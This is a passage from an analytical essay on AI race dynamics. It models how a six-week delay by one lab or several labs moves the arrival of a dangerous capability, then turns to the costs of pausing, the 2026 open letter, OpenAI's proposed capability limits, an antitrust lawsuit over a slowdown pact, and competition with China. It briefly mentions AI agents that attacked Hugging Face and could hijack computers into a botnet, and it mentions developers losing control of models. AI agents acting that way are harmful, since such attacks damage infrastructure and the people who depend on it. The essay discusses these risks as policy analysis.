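Say Heron's lab would reach the capability in month *T* and the next lab *L* months later. If Heron's lab delays by *D* months, it arrives in month *T* + *D*, while its rival still arrives in month *T* + *L*. The date at which anyone has the capability therefore moves by at most

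min(*D*, *L*)

For a delay of 1.5 months, or about six weeks, this gives:

| Lead before the delay | The date moves by | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | Heron's lab, still 1.5 months ahead |
| Half a month | Half a month | The rival, by a month |
| None | Nothing | The rival, by 1.5 months |

A lab in second place can't move the date at all by delaying, because the leader arrives when it would have anyway.

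*D* is the delay to the capability itself. Lifland estimated it at only two to three days for Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Even a one-week lead would be long enough for that two-to-three-day delay to have its full, small effect.

StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the top two public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level. That is consistent with Amodei's remark, which describes the most that usually separates the companies. But the effect of a six-week delay depends on the size of the lead, since it would slow the frontier by the full six weeks if the lab were a few months ahead and not at all if it were tied with a rival that continued.

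Public models may also be a poor guide to the real lead. Anthropic has a stronger model that only its staff use. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra in September. Each lab therefore has to guess its lead, and the average guess is misleading. If leads of 3 months, half a month and zero are equally likely, the average lead is about 1.2 months. But a six-week delay moves the date by an average of only

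(1.5 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67 months

because a long lead can't make up for a short one.

The main advantage of a joint delay by all the leading US labs is that *L* becomes their lead over the first lab outside the group. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With a lead in that range, a joint delay of six weeks would count in full.

### What the rule leaves out

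The rule assumes that the rival carries on as before, but rivals learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil or steal. If a third of Heron's delay passes on to the rival (an invented share), the rival arrives half a month later than planned. With a lead of half a month, the date then moves by a month instead of half a month.

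A lab's slowdown can hold back rivals that copy its models, but how much depends on what the lab slows. Releasing a model later delays rivals that train on its outputs, while anyone who steals the weights has to wait only if the lab delays pretraining. A rival that is already level with the leader probably has less to copy.

A leader that slows down may also give its rivals less reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race. But a rival might also see a chance to overtake and work harder, and then the date would move by less than the rule predicts. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger.

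Rivals may also copy the example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Copying a delay would also set a rival back much more than copying a new safety test, so success with tests doesn't show that rivals would copy delays. Amodei adds in a footnote that a lab can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for protecting a lead above all else.

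Finally, a lab can make its own model safer whatever its rivals do. Suppose Heron and a rival's model each carry a 2% chance of a disaster because their developers lose control of them (invented figures). The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4%

If Heron's lab uses its delay to halve its own risk, the total falls to

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 3%

The lab has removed a quarter of the total risk, even if the date hasn't changed. The reduction is smaller for misuse, because an attacker whom Heron refuses can try the rival's model.

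Most of the remaining 3% comes from the rival, and one careless lab can do a lot of damage. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What slowing down costs a lab

A lab that pauses can usually avoid the expense of idle chips by finding other work for them. That expense could be large. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week, so leaving a tenth of that idle for six weeks would waste about $580 million. The AI Futures Project suggests using the chips to serve customers, which brings in revenue, or for safety research, some of which needs a lot of computing. One of its proposals would have the government require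 companies to use at least 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities and nothing idle, provided that enough customers want to buy.

The larger loss probably comes from releasing a product late. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Neither statement includes an estimate of the loss, and both companies benefit from appearing to make sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

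Slowing down can help a lab keep some of its staff. In August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave OpenAI if it didn't pause, Axios reported. The company had already lost several senior safety staff, though not necessarily over the pace of its work. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. A slowdown could also drive away people who joined to build the most capable models, so the overall effect on staff is hard to predict.

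A lab that delays alone can also lose its lead. If Heron's lab is half a month ahead and delays by six weeks, it ends up a month behind, and customers and new recruits may then prefer the rival. If every lab delays by the same amount, none loses its place. Amodei writes that coordination would therefore give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### Why labs want to slow down together

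Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' problem to a puzzle from game theory. Everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone may lose out. Suppose, using invented scores, that Heron's lab rates slowing down together at 3, racing together at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. If it rates racing while the rival slows down at 4, it does better by racing, whatever the rival does. An agreement to slow down would then need a penalty for breaking it.

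But the lab may be so afraid of what its own model could do that it gives racing alone a score of only 2. It then prefers to slow down as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, so the two labs mainly need a way to check on each other. Lab leaders generally talk as if they were in this position, but they might not act that way if a large lead were within reach.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They warned that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to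 develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for later use and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so it was not simply a staff revolt. Some signatories wanted more than it requested. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He may be right about stopping, but labs have been willing to slow down briefly. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

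Amodei's September plan would go beyond voluntary pauses. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards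 before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as a measure of progress. It is another way of expressing the loss that Pachocki proposed to limit:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

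They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make this commitment. But according to Constantin, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Until someone answers those questions, a lab can support the proposal without changing what it does.

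### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefit. A joint slowdown is awkward under either approach, because its purpose is to make better products arrive later than they would under competition.

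Labs that agreed to slow down together couldn't easily use safety as a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to protect the public. A court might therefore accept that rapid AI development is dangerous and still rule that competitors can't agree to slow it down.

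On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They pay for subscriptions to the companies' chatbots and argue that a joint slowdown makes those subscriptions worth less. They want a court order against the alleged agreement and treble damages, or three times what the subscribers lost. If ten million subscribers had each lost $5 (invented figures), the companies would owe $150 million.

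The plaintiffs allege that Amodei proposed the agreement in his essay and that the heads of the other companies accepted it in public. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between labs, and Altman had replied that OpenAI needn't wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Using such remarks as evidence could make executives reluctant to ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

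An obvious weakness of the case is that agreeing in public that AI should advance more slowly is different from agreeing to slow down. The labs' pauses in 2026 also differed so much in timing and length that they look like separate decisions. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On their theory, Anthropic could delay a training run by six weeks but couldn't agree with OpenAI that both would do so, even though a delay by one lab does less to slow AI development overall.

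Few competition lawyers seem to want a special exemption from antitrust law for AI safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, most contributors opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge their plan before they carry it out. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law.

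Sharing methods for testing models would probably carry fairly low legal risk for labs. An agreement to stop at a particular loss, as Pachocki proposes, comes much closer to a restraint on competition. The government could avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with their rivals.

### Who should set the pace?

The consumers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if society lets private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection without relying on competition law. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that the race for customers and investors is dangerous. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which he considered the leader in that race, and that the company would revise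 them whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside labs without the legal backing that bank supervisors have. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth as much as the lab staff at the next desk, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team suggests this worry is realistic.

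His claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than the November one. In November, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for giving the government power to block both the training and the release of dangerous models. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that obeying such a law shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. These proposals go well beyond self-regulation, though Anthropic could still shape the details in its favour. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The labs' lobbying is therefore better evidence of their intentions than their chief executives' writing.

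How a lab slows down is also evidence about its motives. If Heron's lab delays alone, it puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a commercial motive is less likely, although the lab may hope for a better reputation. If all labs slow down together, the leader keeps its place, so a joint slowdown is more suspicious even though it reduces the risk more. But a rule can be good even if it helps the company that proposes it, so suspicion about the company's motives is a better reason to let someone else write the rule than to reject it.

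The US government is the obvious candidate, but it has been reluctant to regulate AI. President Donald Trump rejected calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### If China continues

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave another reason for that reluctance, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." Curi and colleagues also quote him as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters."

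Bessent's argument is a weak objection to a short delay. If American labs are 6 to 12 months ahead and all of them delay by six weeks, they will still be 4.5 to 10.5 months ahead. On Raschka's measure of general ability, the best open-weight Chinese model trails by only about three months, but a six-week delay would still leave about half of that lead.

The argument is much stronger against a long pause. If American labs stopped for two years and China carried on, a dangerous capability would arrive only 6 to 12 months later, and China would then be 12 to 18 months ahead. American labs might also give up their chance to influence how the most capable systems work. These figures probably overstate how fast Chinese labs would catch up, since they would have less to copy from American ones, but hardly by enough to make it safe for the United States to pause alone for two years.

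Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years safety research needs, and concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

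Amodei wants to negotiate without pausing first and keep export controls, which restrict what American companies can sell to China. If the controls work, they lengthen *L*, so American labs can slow down for longer before China catches up. Under Lifland's plan, China could use the pause to catch up during the talks. Amodei's plan avoids a pause, but China might see no reason to slow down while American labs keep advancing and the United States restricts Chinese access to technology.

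Mowshowitz thinks the United States already has a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That is almost certainly right for a delay of weeks. How much longer American labs could safely wait depends on whether the lead is closer to three months or twelve, and on whether both countries would let inspectors check that a slowdown was real.
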